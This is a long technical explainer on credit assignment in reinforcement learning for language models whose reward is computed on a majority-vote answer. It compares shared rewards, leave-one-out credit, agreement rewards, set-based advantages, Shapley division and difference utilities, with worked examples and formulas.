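# Credit assignment when the reward is computed on a consensus answer and not on each sampled run

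## How runs are sampled, voted on and scored

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Large language models have made it harder because they often receive a single reward based on a final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment and lists the units usually considered for credit, including tokens (words or pieces of words), reasoning steps, tool calls and agents in a team.

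A model or a team of agents often answers the same question several times, and a vote picks the final answer. If only the final answer is scored, the training method still has to set the reward or penalty for each attempt, including those that voted for a different answer.

### Sampling and voting

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one at random, appending it and repeating the process. Two attempts at the same question can therefore differ in their reasoning and final answers. A *sampled run*, also called a rollout or a response in papers, is one complete attempt, from the question to a final answer.

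Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this variation. They had a model write out its reasoning many times over, set the reasoning aside, and kept the answer that the largest number of runs had reached:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer of run $i$, and the term inside the sum is 1 when that answer equals $a$ and 0 otherwise. They named the method self-consistency. Most later work calls it majority voting, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. With 40 runs per question, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 56.5% for a single run that always chose the most likely token. UL2, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1%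 to 7.3%.

They explained this by hypothesizing that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. If so, the vote can be right even when most runs are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time, where the vote still recovers the right answer provided the wrong runs' answers differ enough from one another.

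*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats the vote as a statistical estimate of the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time. A majority vote over five independent runs returns the first answer with probability 68%. By the paper's simplest bound, which is cautious, 150 runs are enough to raise that probability to 95%. If the first answer is correct, voting over five runs raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, and more runs push it toward 100%. If the second answer is correct instead, accuracy falls from 40% to 32% with five runs and approaches zero as runs are added. A question on which the most frequent answer is wrong is called a *majority error*.

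The count also depends on small rules that papers tend to leave in an appendix. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), for instance, a program reads each run's answer from the last boxed expression in its final 400 characters. A run without a readable answer is excluded from the vote and gets a reward of 0, and a tie goes to the answer that appeared first in the group.

### From a reward to a change in the model

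Policy-gradient training turns rewards into changes in probabilities. The "policy" is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible run $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a question $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the founding family of rules, REINFORCE. For a language model, with the notation of *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the rule comes to

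$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $R(x,y)$ is the reward of one run, and $b(x)$ is a baseline, a reference level for question $x$. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make run $y$ more likely. The difference $R - b$ is the run's *advantage*. The update makes the run more likely if its advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative, and has almost no effect if it is near zero.

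*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against reading the baseline as a penalty or a bonus, because a baseline that does not depend on the run leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only how noisy it is. The probabilities of all possible runs sum to one whatever the parameters are, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, and so does any constant times it. In a single batch of runs, however, the baseline does determine whether a particular run's probability goes up or down.

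*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which takes the baseline from the runs themselves. The trainer samples $G$ runs on one question (64 in the original experiments), collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and gives run $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the *group baseline*. Every token in the run then receives the same $\hat A_i$. Zhang calls this a crude approximation but says it works for shorter runs. It is crude for long runs, such as those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that averages about 23,000 tokens per run on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest.

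The group mean includes the run's own reward, so it is not independent of the run. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless, because subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the average reward of the other runs and multiplying the difference by $(G-1)/G$, a factor that the learning rate absorbs.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets. When rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong and $k$ of $G$ runs are right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is small when $k$ is near 0 or $G$. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves it out. The practical effect seems to depend on scale. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with one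 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps, and Dr. GRPO finished at 0.529 and 0.544 on two random seeds against 0.526 for the standard rule, a gap no larger than the spread between seeds. The division cannot turn a reward into a penalty, because it multiplies all advantages in a group by the same positive number.

When every run in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight runs per question, this happens to 44% of groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. It happens there because problems are too easy or too hard. If the reward is identical for all runs by construction, it happens to every group.

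### Two arrangements under one name

"Consensus reward" can mean either of two arrangements, and they have little in common beyond the vote.

In one of them, the vote chooses an answer and something outside the vote judges it: a reference answer, a test suite, a user's verdict. That judgement is the *external score*. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as

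$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\mathrm{maj}(a_1,\ldots,a_k))\,\big]$$

where maj picks the most frequent of $k$ answers, at random in a tie, and $r$ scores that answer alone. The most direct way to train toward this goal is to take the one score and attach it to all $k$ runs, as a *shared reward*. The idea has a long ancestry. In the small networks that Williams studied, each unit was a little learner of its own, and all of them received one broadcast number. He proved that the average update still points toward higher expected reward, although no unit ever finds out what it contributed. The price is noise, and Tang and colleagues note that for a $k$-run goal the noise grows with $k$. Their own proposal is leave-one-out credit, which pays a run the voted answer's score with the run included minus the score with it removed.

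In the other arrangement, the vote determines the reward directly instead of selecting an answer to be scored. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train on questions without reference answers, a setting they call test-time reinforcement learning. They treat the most frequent answer as the label and give each run 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. This is an *agreement reward*, and it is calculated without the true answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most frequent answer may be a systematic mistake, especially on complex problems.

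Some systems combine agreement with the consensus answer and other measures in a single reward. In *Symphony-Coord*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns which agent should handle which piece of a task. After the vote, it computes each reward from credit for finishing without an error, a *winner bonus* for agreeing with the voted output, a correctness term when reference answers are available, and a deduction for slowness. They cap the winner bonus and warn that agreement may reinforce common wrong answers when the agents share a bias.

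### Five runs, two answers

Suppose five runs on one question answer A, A, A, B and B, so the voted answer is A. The table gives each run's reward, followed in brackets by its advantage after subtracting the group baseline.

| Scheme | A correct: each A run | A correct: each B run | B correct: each A run | B correct: each B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 1 (+0.4) | 0 (−0.6) | 0 (−0.4) | 1 (+0.6) |
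| Shared reward | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Agreement reward | 1 (+0.4) | 0 (−0.6) | 1 (+0.4) | 0 (−0.6) |

If A is correct, individual scoring gives the three A runs 1 and the other two 0. Subtracting the group baseline of 0.6 leaves +0.4 and −0.6, so training favours the A runs. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, 0.49, giving about +0.82 and −1.22.) The agreement reward gives the same numbers because the majority answer is correct. The shared reward gives all five runs credit, including the two wrong ones.

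Now suppose B is correct. Individual scoring pushes the two B runs up and the three A runs down. The shared reward is 0 for all five runs because the voted answer is wrong, so the two correct runs are treated the same as the three wrong ones. The agreement reward is unchanged, so it now rewards only the wrong runs, and every advantage has the wrong sign. This complete reversal happens only when the runs give just two different answers. If the runs had answered A, A, A, B, C with B correct, the agreement reward would at least have pushed C down. If the correct answer were a third one that none of the five runs reached, individual scoring would not change the model, but the agreement reward would still push it toward A.

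The shared-reward row contains only zeros because subtracting the group mean from five equal rewards gives zero for every run. Using a shared reward in GRPO unchanged therefore produces no training. The baseline has to come from somewhere else, such as the average score on earlier questions. If that baseline is 0.5, all five runs get +0.5 when A is correct and −0.5 when B is correct. Good and bad runs in the same group still get the same value, so the model can only learn from comparisons across many groups, where runs with the right answer are somewhat more common when the vote succeeded.

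### Why anyone would score only the voted answer

Individual scores look better in every column of that table, so scoring the consensus answer needs a defence. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) offer one in *Compute Aligned Training*. They argue that if predictions at deployment come from the voting procedure, training should aim at the procedure's output rather than at the single run.

Another reason is that no other feedback may exist. A user who sees only the consensus answer can accept or reject it, but can't judge the others. The verdict can still contain more information than a shared reward uses. If a question has a single right answer and A is correct, both B runs must be wrong, so the trainer could reconstruct all five individual scores. If A is wrong, the trainer knows that the three A runs were wrong but not whether the two B runs were right, and a shared reward could score them as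 wrong when they were correct.

The remaining defence is that vote accuracy and single-run accuracy are different goals, and a model can do better on one while doing worse on the other. For example, a test might have two questions, each with two possible answers. One model is right 60% of the time on both, so its single-run accuracy is 60%. A second model is always right on the first question and right 40% of the time on the second, for an average of 70%. With a five-run vote, the first model scores 68% and the second 66%. With very many runs, the first approaches 100% and the second 50%. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe how the same mismatch wastes training effort. A correct answer with probability 0.35 already tends to win the vote if the most likely wrong answer has probability 0.1, yet ordinary training treats 0.35 as a large error and keeps pushing it toward 1, far higher than it needs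 to be to win.

It is unclear how often the two goals diverge. *DeepSeekMath* scored every run separately and still improved the accuracy of the vote, so individual scoring can evidently serve the vote well. The chance that at least one of several runs was right did not rise. The vote result matters for Tang and colleagues' experiments on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with reference answers. Scoring each run there takes no extra work, so only a real difference between the two goals could justify scoring the vote instead.

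## The mathematics of dividing one score among many runs

Write $f(y_1,\ldots,y_k)$ for the external score of the answer that $k$ sampled runs vote for: 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong, and the average over the random draw when answers tie for first place. Training toward the vote then means raising

$$J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\ldots,y_k\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(y_1,\ldots,y_k)\big]$$

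which is the voted accuracy on question $x$. Every scheme below gives each run a number, its credit, to use in place of the advantage. A scheme is *unbiased* if its average update points along the slope of $J_k$. Two unbiased schemes can still treat a particular group of runs very differently, and a trainer only ever has particular groups to work with.

### The shared reward

The model draws its runs independently, so the probability of a whole group is the product of the runs' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Applying the REINFORCE rule to the group gives

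$$\nabla_\theta J_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[f(y_1,\ldots,y_k)\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i\Big],\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $g_i$ is the direction that makes run $i$ more likely. Tang and colleagues start from this formula. All $k$ directions have the same multiplier, so it is the shared reward, and it is unbiased even though it pays wrong runs whenever the vote comes out right.

The undeserved rewards cancel out over many groups. Suppose five runs vote between two possible answers and the model is right half the time. A correct run is rewarded if at least two of the other four are also correct, which happens 69% of the time. A wrong run is rewarded if at least three of the other four are correct, which happens 31% of the time. Both kinds of run are sometimes rewarded only because of the other runs' answers, but correct runs are rewarded more often, and only the difference affects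 the average update.

Any single update is still noisy. The $g_i$ are independent and average to zero, so the variance of their sum is $k$ times the variance of one. The common multiplier prevents the errors of different runs from averaging out, so the variance of the update grows in proportion to $k$, whereas it shrinks as $1/k$ when each run has its own score and the trainer averages. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) measured the effect of team size using GSM8K problems. Each agent writes an answer, and a router picks one instead of taking a vote. Only the picked answer earns a score. For one of the agent roles, a credit based on removing the agent had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward with three agents, 0.15 times with six and 0.09 times with nine.

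### How voted accuracy depends on the single run

With two possible answers and a single-run accuracy of $p$, a five-run vote is right when three, four or five runs are right:

$$V(p)=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5,\qquad V'(p)=30p^2(1-p)^2$$

A run is *pivotal* if removing or changing it could alter the voted answer. With five runs, a given run is pivotal exactly when the other four split two against two, which has probability $6p^2(1-p)^2$. The slope is five times this probability because any of the five runs might be pivotal.

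With five runs, the slope of majority-vote accuracy with respect to $p$ is 1.875 at $p=0.5$ and 0.243 at $p=0.1$. The slope is never negative, so with two answers, training on the vote never pushes the model toward the wrong one, even when the wrong one wins nearly every time. But the push is weakest when the wrong answer wins most often. Single-run accuracy has a slope of 1 everywhere, so scoring the vote gives the stronger push only when $p$ is between about 0.24 and 0.76. The contrast grows with more runs. With fifteen, the slope is 3.14 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.0025 at $p=0.1$, where the model learns almost nothing from the question.

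With three or more possible answers, a wrong answer can make the right one more likely to win by splitting the wrong votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, a popular wrong answer 80% and a rare wrong answer 10%. A vote over three runs, with ties broken at random, is right 4.4% of the time. If a particular run gives the right answer, this rises to 24.3%. It falls to 1.7% if the run gives the popular wrong answer, but rises to 6.3% if it gives the rare one, because that run can create a three-way tie in which the right answer has a one-in-three chance. The correct gradient of voted accuracy therefore makes the rare wrong answer more likely too, which is a result of choosing the vote as the goal and not a flaw in the estimator.

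### Leave-one-out credit

With $y_{-i}$ for the group without run $i$, the credit that Tang and colleagues propose to reduce the noise is

$$A_i=f(y_1,\ldots,y_k)-f(y_{-i})$$

The proof that this is unbiased takes two facts. The direction $g_i$ averages to zero, as it does for any run. And $f(y_{-i})$ depends only on the other runs, which the model drew independently of run $i$. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

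$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(y_{-i})\,g_i\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y_{-i})\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_i\big]=0$$

So subtracting $f(y_{-i})$ from run $i$'s share of the shared-reward gradient leaves its average unchanged, and summing over $i$ gives $\nabla_\theta J_k$ again. Ben-Gal and Tong prove more generally that any baseline works if its average is the same whatever run $i$ produced. They also show that giving the score only to the agent whose answer the router picked is generally biased, because that rule depends on the agent's own output in a way that lets it gain by taking selection away from others.

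With the five runs A, A, A, B, B, removing an A run leaves a two-two tie, which scores 0.5 on average. If A is correct, the score drops from 1 to 0.5, so each A run gets a credit of +0.5. If B is correct, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, so each A run gets −0.5. Removing a B run leaves A ahead by three to one and doesn't change the score, so B runs get 0 in both cases. When B is correct, this credit doesn't penalise the B runs, whereas the shared reward did, but B becomes more likely only because A becomes less likely.

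If the winner leads by two votes or more, removing any one run doesn't change the winner, so every run gets 0. Runs can get a nonzero score when the lead is exactly one vote, which Tang and colleagues give as the only such case, or when there is a tie for first place. In A, A, B, B, C with A correct, for example, each A run gets +0.5 and each B run gets −0.5. With two possible answers and five runs, a three-two split happens 62.5% of the time when each run has probability $p=0.5$ of being correct, and 8.1% of the time when $p=0.1$. On the harder question, the model therefore learns nothing from about eleven of every twelve groups, and in nine-tenths of the rest, the only signal is a penalty for the runs in the wrong majority.

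Leave-one-out credit also sometimes needs a second external score per question, for the runner-up, whereas the shared reward needs only one. If a user rejects A, the trainer must know whether B was right before it can decide whether the A runs get −0.5 or 0.

Does it reduce noise, then? Usually, but not always. As a rough measure, take the expected sum of the squared credits, which is proportional to the noise if the runs' directions are about equally long and unrelated to each other. For five runs and two answers:

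| Credit | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, fixed baseline of 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Shared reward, baseline equal to the question's own voted accuracy | 1.25 | 0.042 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.47 | 0.061 |

Leave-one-out credit is far better than a shared reward with a baseline borrowed from other questions, but at $p=0.1$ a shared reward with an accurate baseline is even less noisy. The vote nearly always fails there, so the accurate baseline is close to zero and a failed group produces almost no update. Leave-one-out credit still applies three penalties of 0.5 after each narrow loss. However, the trainer has to know the accurate baseline, which is 0.0086 here.

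Ben-Gal and Tong explain why no general ranking exists. They split the noise of any such credit into a floor that no baseline removes, a term for how far the baseline is from the best one, and a term for errors in estimating the credit. The last term can be much larger than the other two. In their routed teams, the exact removal credit had 0.37 times the noise of the shared reward. An estimate of the same credit, which divided by the router's selection probabilities, had 1.9 times the noise of the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times after training, when the router had become confident and some probabilities were tiny. A vote involves no such division, so leave-one-out credit avoids this problem as long as the runner-up's score is available.

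### Subtracting the mean credit

If a trainer passes leave-one-out credits to GRPO as rewards, GRPO subtracts their group mean, as it does with any reward. In the five-run example with B correct, the credits are −0.5 for the three A runs and 0 for the two B runs, so the mean is −0.3. Subtracting it leaves −0.2 for the A runs and +0.3 for the B runs. With A correct, the A runs get +0.2 and the B runs get −0.3. In both cases, correct runs get positive credit and incorrect runs get negative credit, even when the correct runs lose the vote.

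In the first section, subtracting the group mean from individual rewards did no harm. Here it changes the goal. Writing it out,

$$A'_i=A_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_j=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(y_{-j})-f(y_{-i})$$

and the score of the full vote has dropped out. The last term still averages to zero against $g_i$, for the same reason as before. What remains is a shared reward equal to the average score of the $k$ smaller votes, each with one run missing. Tang and colleagues conclude that this version optimises

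$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(y_{-j})\Big]=J_{k-1}$$

So the bias amounts to training for a vote with one fewer run. In the example, removing one of the five runs produces a tie in three cases and leaves A ahead in two, so the group's result counts as 0.7 times A's score plus 0.3 times B's.

That bias is mild, and it may even help when the majority is wrong. With two possible answers and ties broken at random, a four-run vote is exactly as accurate as a three-run vote, whose accuracy has slope $6p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$ this slope is 0.54, more than twice the 0.243 of the five-run vote. But once the lead reaches two, the mean-subtracted credit is still zero for every run, because all the smaller votes have the same winner.

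Other work has accepted a bias for the same reason. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, train a model to maximize the probability that at least one of $k$ runs is correct. Leave-one-out credit is zero whenever two or more runs succeed, because removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged. They instead pick one successful run at random and give it the advantage $1-m/k$, where $m$ is the number of successes. They state that this gives a biased estimate of the original gradient.

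### Averaging over smaller votes

Leaving out one run produces votes of size $k-1$, and leaving out more produces smaller votes, which a minority answer can win more easily. Tang and colleagues describe a range of subset sizes for the at-least-one-success goal, from the full group down to single runs. Work on *set reinforcement learning*, which scores sets of runs instead of single runs, builds a whole training method on subsets.

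Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the framework, with a goal that rewards a set for being both successful and varied. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, made it practical for language models. The trainer draws $N$ runs on a question, forms subsets of size $n$ from them, and scores each subset. A run's *marginal set advantage* is the average score of the subsets that contain it, minus the average over all subsets:

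$$A^{\mathrm{marg}}_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{G\ni i}f(G)-\operatorname*{mean}_{G}f(G)$$

If the trainer scores every subset, the overall average is a mixture of the subsets with the run and those without it, in proportions $n/N$ and $1-n/N$. The formula then becomes

$$A^{\mathrm{marg}}_i=\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{G\ni i}f(G)-\operatorname*{mean}_{G\not\ni i}f(G)\Big)$$

which is a comparison of votes with the run and votes without it. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting update is unbiased up to a constant factor. The goal it follows is the $n$-run vote, however many runs the trainer drew.

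Scoring subsets of runs can credit a correct minority that leave-one-out credit ignores. Suppose eight runs split five for A and three for B, and B is correct. Removing any one run still leaves A the winner, so leave-one-out credit on the eight-run vote is zero for every run. Of the 56 subsets of three runs, however, 16 have a B majority, and each B run gets +0.24 while each A run gets −0.14. If seven runs choose A and only one chooses B, no subset of three has a B majority, so this method gives the B run no credit either.

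The computation required depends on how each subset is scored. Eight runs contain 70 subsets of size four, and the number grows quickly with more runs. Majority voting still needs little computation, because once the trainer knows which distinct answers are right, it can score each subset by counting votes and looking up whether the winning answer is right. Poly-EPO multiplies average reward by the number of distinct reasoning strategies, so a second language model must first sort the runs by strategy. *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) needs the most computation per subset, because a model reads the runs in the subset and writes a new final answer from them. Each subset then needs new runs of its own, and the method scores only a random selection of subsets. Its objective includes majority voting as the special case in which the model copies a run that has the most frequent answer.

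### Shapley division

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the value that a group creates among its members. Imagine the runs arriving one at a time in random order, and record how much each changes the score on arrival. The Shapley value is a run's average change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\ldots,k\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

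with $f(\varnothing)=0$. The shares add up to the score of the whole group, which neither leave-one-out credit nor the marginal set advantage guarantees.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, apply the Shapley value to a related problem, in which a model writes several suggestions in one response and the response is scored by its best suggestion. Ordinary GRPO gives every suggestion this shared reward, so weak suggestions get as much credit as a strong one. If a user rates three suggestions 5, 4 and 3, each gets 5. ShapE-GRPO instead gives them 7.5, 4.5 and 3, which are their Shapley values multiplied by the number of suggestions to keep the scale comparable. With right-or-wrong scores, if $m$ of $K$ suggestions are correct, each correct one gets $K/m$ and each wrong one gets 0. The general Shapley formula requires a number of evaluations that grows as $2^K$, but for a best-of-the-set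 score, Ai and colleagues reduce the work to order $K^2$ by sorting the suggestions.

A vote needs a different shortcut. Its result depends only on how many runs chose each answer, so the five-run example has 12 different counts to consider instead of 32 subsets. If A is correct, the A runs get +0.47 each and the B runs get −0.2 each. If B is correct, the A runs get −0.27 each and the B runs get +0.4 each, so the correct minority gets more credit than the majority even though it lost the vote.

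The question is what a model trained this way would learn. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways of taking an agent out: deleting its output, or replacing it with an average over what the agent might have produced. Under replacement, they show, every term in the Shapley average is an unbiased credit. Under deletion only the leave-one-out term has that guarantee. For independent runs and a vote, the average update under deletion works out to the gradient of

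$$J_1+\tfrac12J_2+\tfrac13J_3+\cdots+\tfrac1kJ_k$$

because a run that joins $m-1$ others takes part in an $m$-run vote. This is a blend of vote accuracies of every size, and single-run accuracy has the largest weight. At $p=0.1$ with five runs, the slope of the blend is 1.86, of which the terms $J_1$ and $J_2$ contribute 1.5 (with two answers and random ties, a two-run vote is no better than a single run). Shapley credit keeps working on strong majority errors mainly because it is, to a large extent, individual scoring. It also needs the same information, since a lone first arrival elects its own answer and the trainer must therefore know the score of every answer in the group.

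### Difference and aristocrat utilities

Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied this problem two decades before it arose with language models. They asked how to reward many small learning agents so that the whole system does well. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* sets two requirements for an agent's reward. The reward should be *factored*, meaning that if the other agents' actions are fixed, whatever raises the agent's reward also raises the system's score. It should also be *learnable*, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own actions. A shared reward is factored by definition, but it becomes less learnable as the group grows.

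Their solution is a family of *difference utilities*,

$$U_i=G(z)-D(z_{-i})$$

where $G$ is the system's score for the joint action $z$, and $D$ is any function of the other agents' actions. Since agent $i$ cannot influence $D$, the subtraction never alters which of its actions is best. One member of the family fixes the agent's action at some default and takes the difference. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the result as the change that would follow if the agent "had never existed", and the usual name, *wonderful life utility*, refers to Frank Capra's film. With absence as the default, it is leave-one-out credit.

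The *aristocrat utility* makes a different comparison. It keeps the other agents' actions and averages over what agent $i$ might have done instead. For a vote this is

$$U_i=f(y_1,\ldots,y_k)-\mathbb{E}_{y'_i\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y_1,\ldots,y'_i,\ldots,y_k)\big]$$

Tumer and Wolpert show that, under approximations they describe as benign, this choice of $D$ makes a difference utility as learnable as possible. In one experiment, 100 agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a combined reading. Agents with the shared reward had difficulty learning. The aristocrat utility did best, and a simple search came in between.

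If a model gives answer A 60% of the time, each A run in the group A, A, A, B, B gets an aristocrat credit of +0.4 when A is correct and −0.4 when B is, and the B runs get 0. The pattern matches leave-one-out credit, except that the amount depends on how unlikely the run's answer was. On a question the model gets right 10% of the time, a run that decides the vote gets +0.9 if it is correct and −0.1 if it is wrong. By the rough measure used above, the noise in aristocrat credit is 0.022 at $p=0.1$, about a third of the noise in leave-one-out credit and half of that in the shared reward with an accurate baseline. At $p=0.5$, aristocrat and leave-one-out credit are identical.

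The trainer has to know the model's answer probabilities, but estimating them from the other runs in the group reproduces leave-one-out credit. With two answers and an odd number of runs, a run is pivotal only when the others are evenly split, so the estimated probability of A in those cases is always 0.5. A better estimate has to use data from outside the group, such as earlier runs on the same question.

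Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, extend the idea to teams whose members act in turn and see what came before. Resampling one agent's action while keeping everyone else's makes little sense there, because later agents would have responded differently. The sequential version compares the expected team reward $R$ just after agent $k$ acts with the expected reward just before:

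$$A_k=\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_k]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}]$$

These credits add up to the difference between the expected reward after every agent has acted and the expected reward at the start. The method suits a chain of agents but is a poor fit for independent agents voting in parallel, because their order would be arbitrary and the credits depend heavily on it. Suppose A is the correct answer and each of five runs has a 50% chance of giving it. In the order A, A, A, B, B, the third A run settles the vote and gets +0.125. In the order B, B, A, A, A, the last A run settles it and gets +0.5.

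To avoid extra reward calls, COSAC fits a formula to the rewards in a batch and uses it to score imagined continuations generated by the current model. In its basic form, the formula adds up separate contributions from each agent. The credits are therefore precise when rewards are additive, and in a simulation with 16 agents and additive rewards, their error was 30 times smaller than that of a shared reward. A vote isn't additive, because the value of one more vote for A depends on how many A already has. Deshmukh and colleagues test an extreme case of this problem, a two-agent game that rewards matching parity. The additive formula explained 18% of the variation in new rewards, and adding terms for pairs of actions raised this to 64%. Pair terms may not be enough for a five-run vote, which also has interactions among three or more runs.

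### Is leave-one-out credit ruled out?

The papers on set reinforcement learning reject leave-one-out credit for their goals. The 2025 paper by Hamid and colleagues requires all runs in a set to receive the same signal and presents this as a departure from Tang and colleagues. Orney and colleagues call leave-one-out estimators "disallowed", and SPIRAL, by Hamid and colleagues, calls them "strictly precluded". Tang and colleagues prove that the same estimator is unbiased for any goal of the form $J_k$, which would contradict these statements if both were about the gradient.

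The set papers' prohibition is mistaken as a claim about expected gradients. Their reason is that the baseline must not depend on any run in the set. That condition is safe for a single baseline that multiplies all $k$ directions at once, but leave-one-out credit uses $k$ baselines, one for each direction, and each has to be independent of only one run. For example, with five runs and $p=0.1$, the vote is right 5.23% of the time given a correct run and 0.37% of the time given a wrong one, so under the shared reward the two kinds of run differ by 0.0486 in expected credit. With leave-one-out, the expected credit is +0.0243 for a correct run and −0.0243 for a wrong one, which is the same difference.

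Set reinforcement learning covers goals that no fixed reward for single runs can reproduce, such as voted accuracy. One could reserve the name for methods that give every member of a set the same signal, but that choice doesn't affect which estimators work.

The schemes do differ in a finite sample, as the running example shows. The last column gives the goal that the average update follows, up to a constant factor.

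| Credit for A, A, A, B, B | A correct: A run | A correct: B run | B correct: A run | B correct: B run | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, baseline 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | five-run vote |
| Leave-one-out | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | five-run vote |
| Aristocrat, A drawn 60% of the time | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | five-run vote |
| Leave-one-out minus its mean | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | four-run vote |
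| Marginal set advantage, subsets of four | +0.05 | −0.075 | −0.05 | +0.075 | four-run vote |
| Marginal set advantage, subsets of three | +0.13 | −0.2 | −0.13 | +0.2 | three-run vote |
| Shapley, by deletion | +0.47 | −0.2 | −0.27 | +0.4 | blend of all sizes |

The set papers' own practical recipe gives different runs different credit, because each run belongs to a different collection of subsets. The rows for mean-subtracted leave-one-out and for subsets of four also differ only by a factor of four. This is no accident of the example. When $n=N-1$, each subset is the group with one run missing, and the subsets that contain run $i$ are all of them except the one that leaves it out. Writing $\bar f$ for the average score of the $N$ subsets,

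$$A^{\mathrm{marg}}_i=\frac{N\bar f-f(y_{-i})}{N-1}-\bar f=\frac{\bar f-f(y_{-i})}{N-1}=\frac{A'_i}{N-1}$$

So at that subset size, the marginal set advantage is a scaled-down version of Tang and colleagues' mean-subtracted leave-one-out credit. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would remove the difference in scale.

The remaining argument for subsets is practical and reasonable. Smaller subsets give a signal in groups where removing one run changes nothing. They also let the trainer control the amount of computation when a model, instead of a count, combines the runs. Leave-one-out credit for $n$ runs needs $n+1$ combined answers, one for the full set and one for each set with a run removed. With random subsets, the trainer can choose how many combined answers to compute.

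## The mathematics of paying runs that sided with the winner

The schemes in the previous section all divide up an external score. A training method can also pay a run for its vote, as Guan and colleagues do when they add a winner bonus to terms for validity, correctness and speed. Such post-vote reward shaping has the general form

$$r_i = u_i + w\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=\hat a) + c\,\mathbb{1}(\hat a=a^*)$$

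where $a_i$ is the run's answer, $\hat a$ the voted answer and $a^*$ the true one. The base term $u_i$ covers whatever depends on the run alone, such as finishing without an error or taking too long. The winner bonus $w$ goes to each run that gave the voted answer, right or wrong. The correctness term $c$ goes to all the runs or to none, so by itself it is a shared reward.

### What each term teaches

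Suppose there are two possible answers and the baseline does not depend on the run. The average update then makes the correct answer more likely exactly when the expected reward is higher for a correct run than for a wrong one. Each term contributes separately to the difference between these expected rewards.

The base term contributes nothing if correct and wrong runs are equally likely to finish and equally fast, but often they aren't. If correct runs tend to be longer, a deduction for slowness penalizes them more than wrong runs.

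The other two terms depend on how the remaining runs voted. Take five runs and a single-run accuracy of $p=0.4$. Of the other four runs, the number that are correct is

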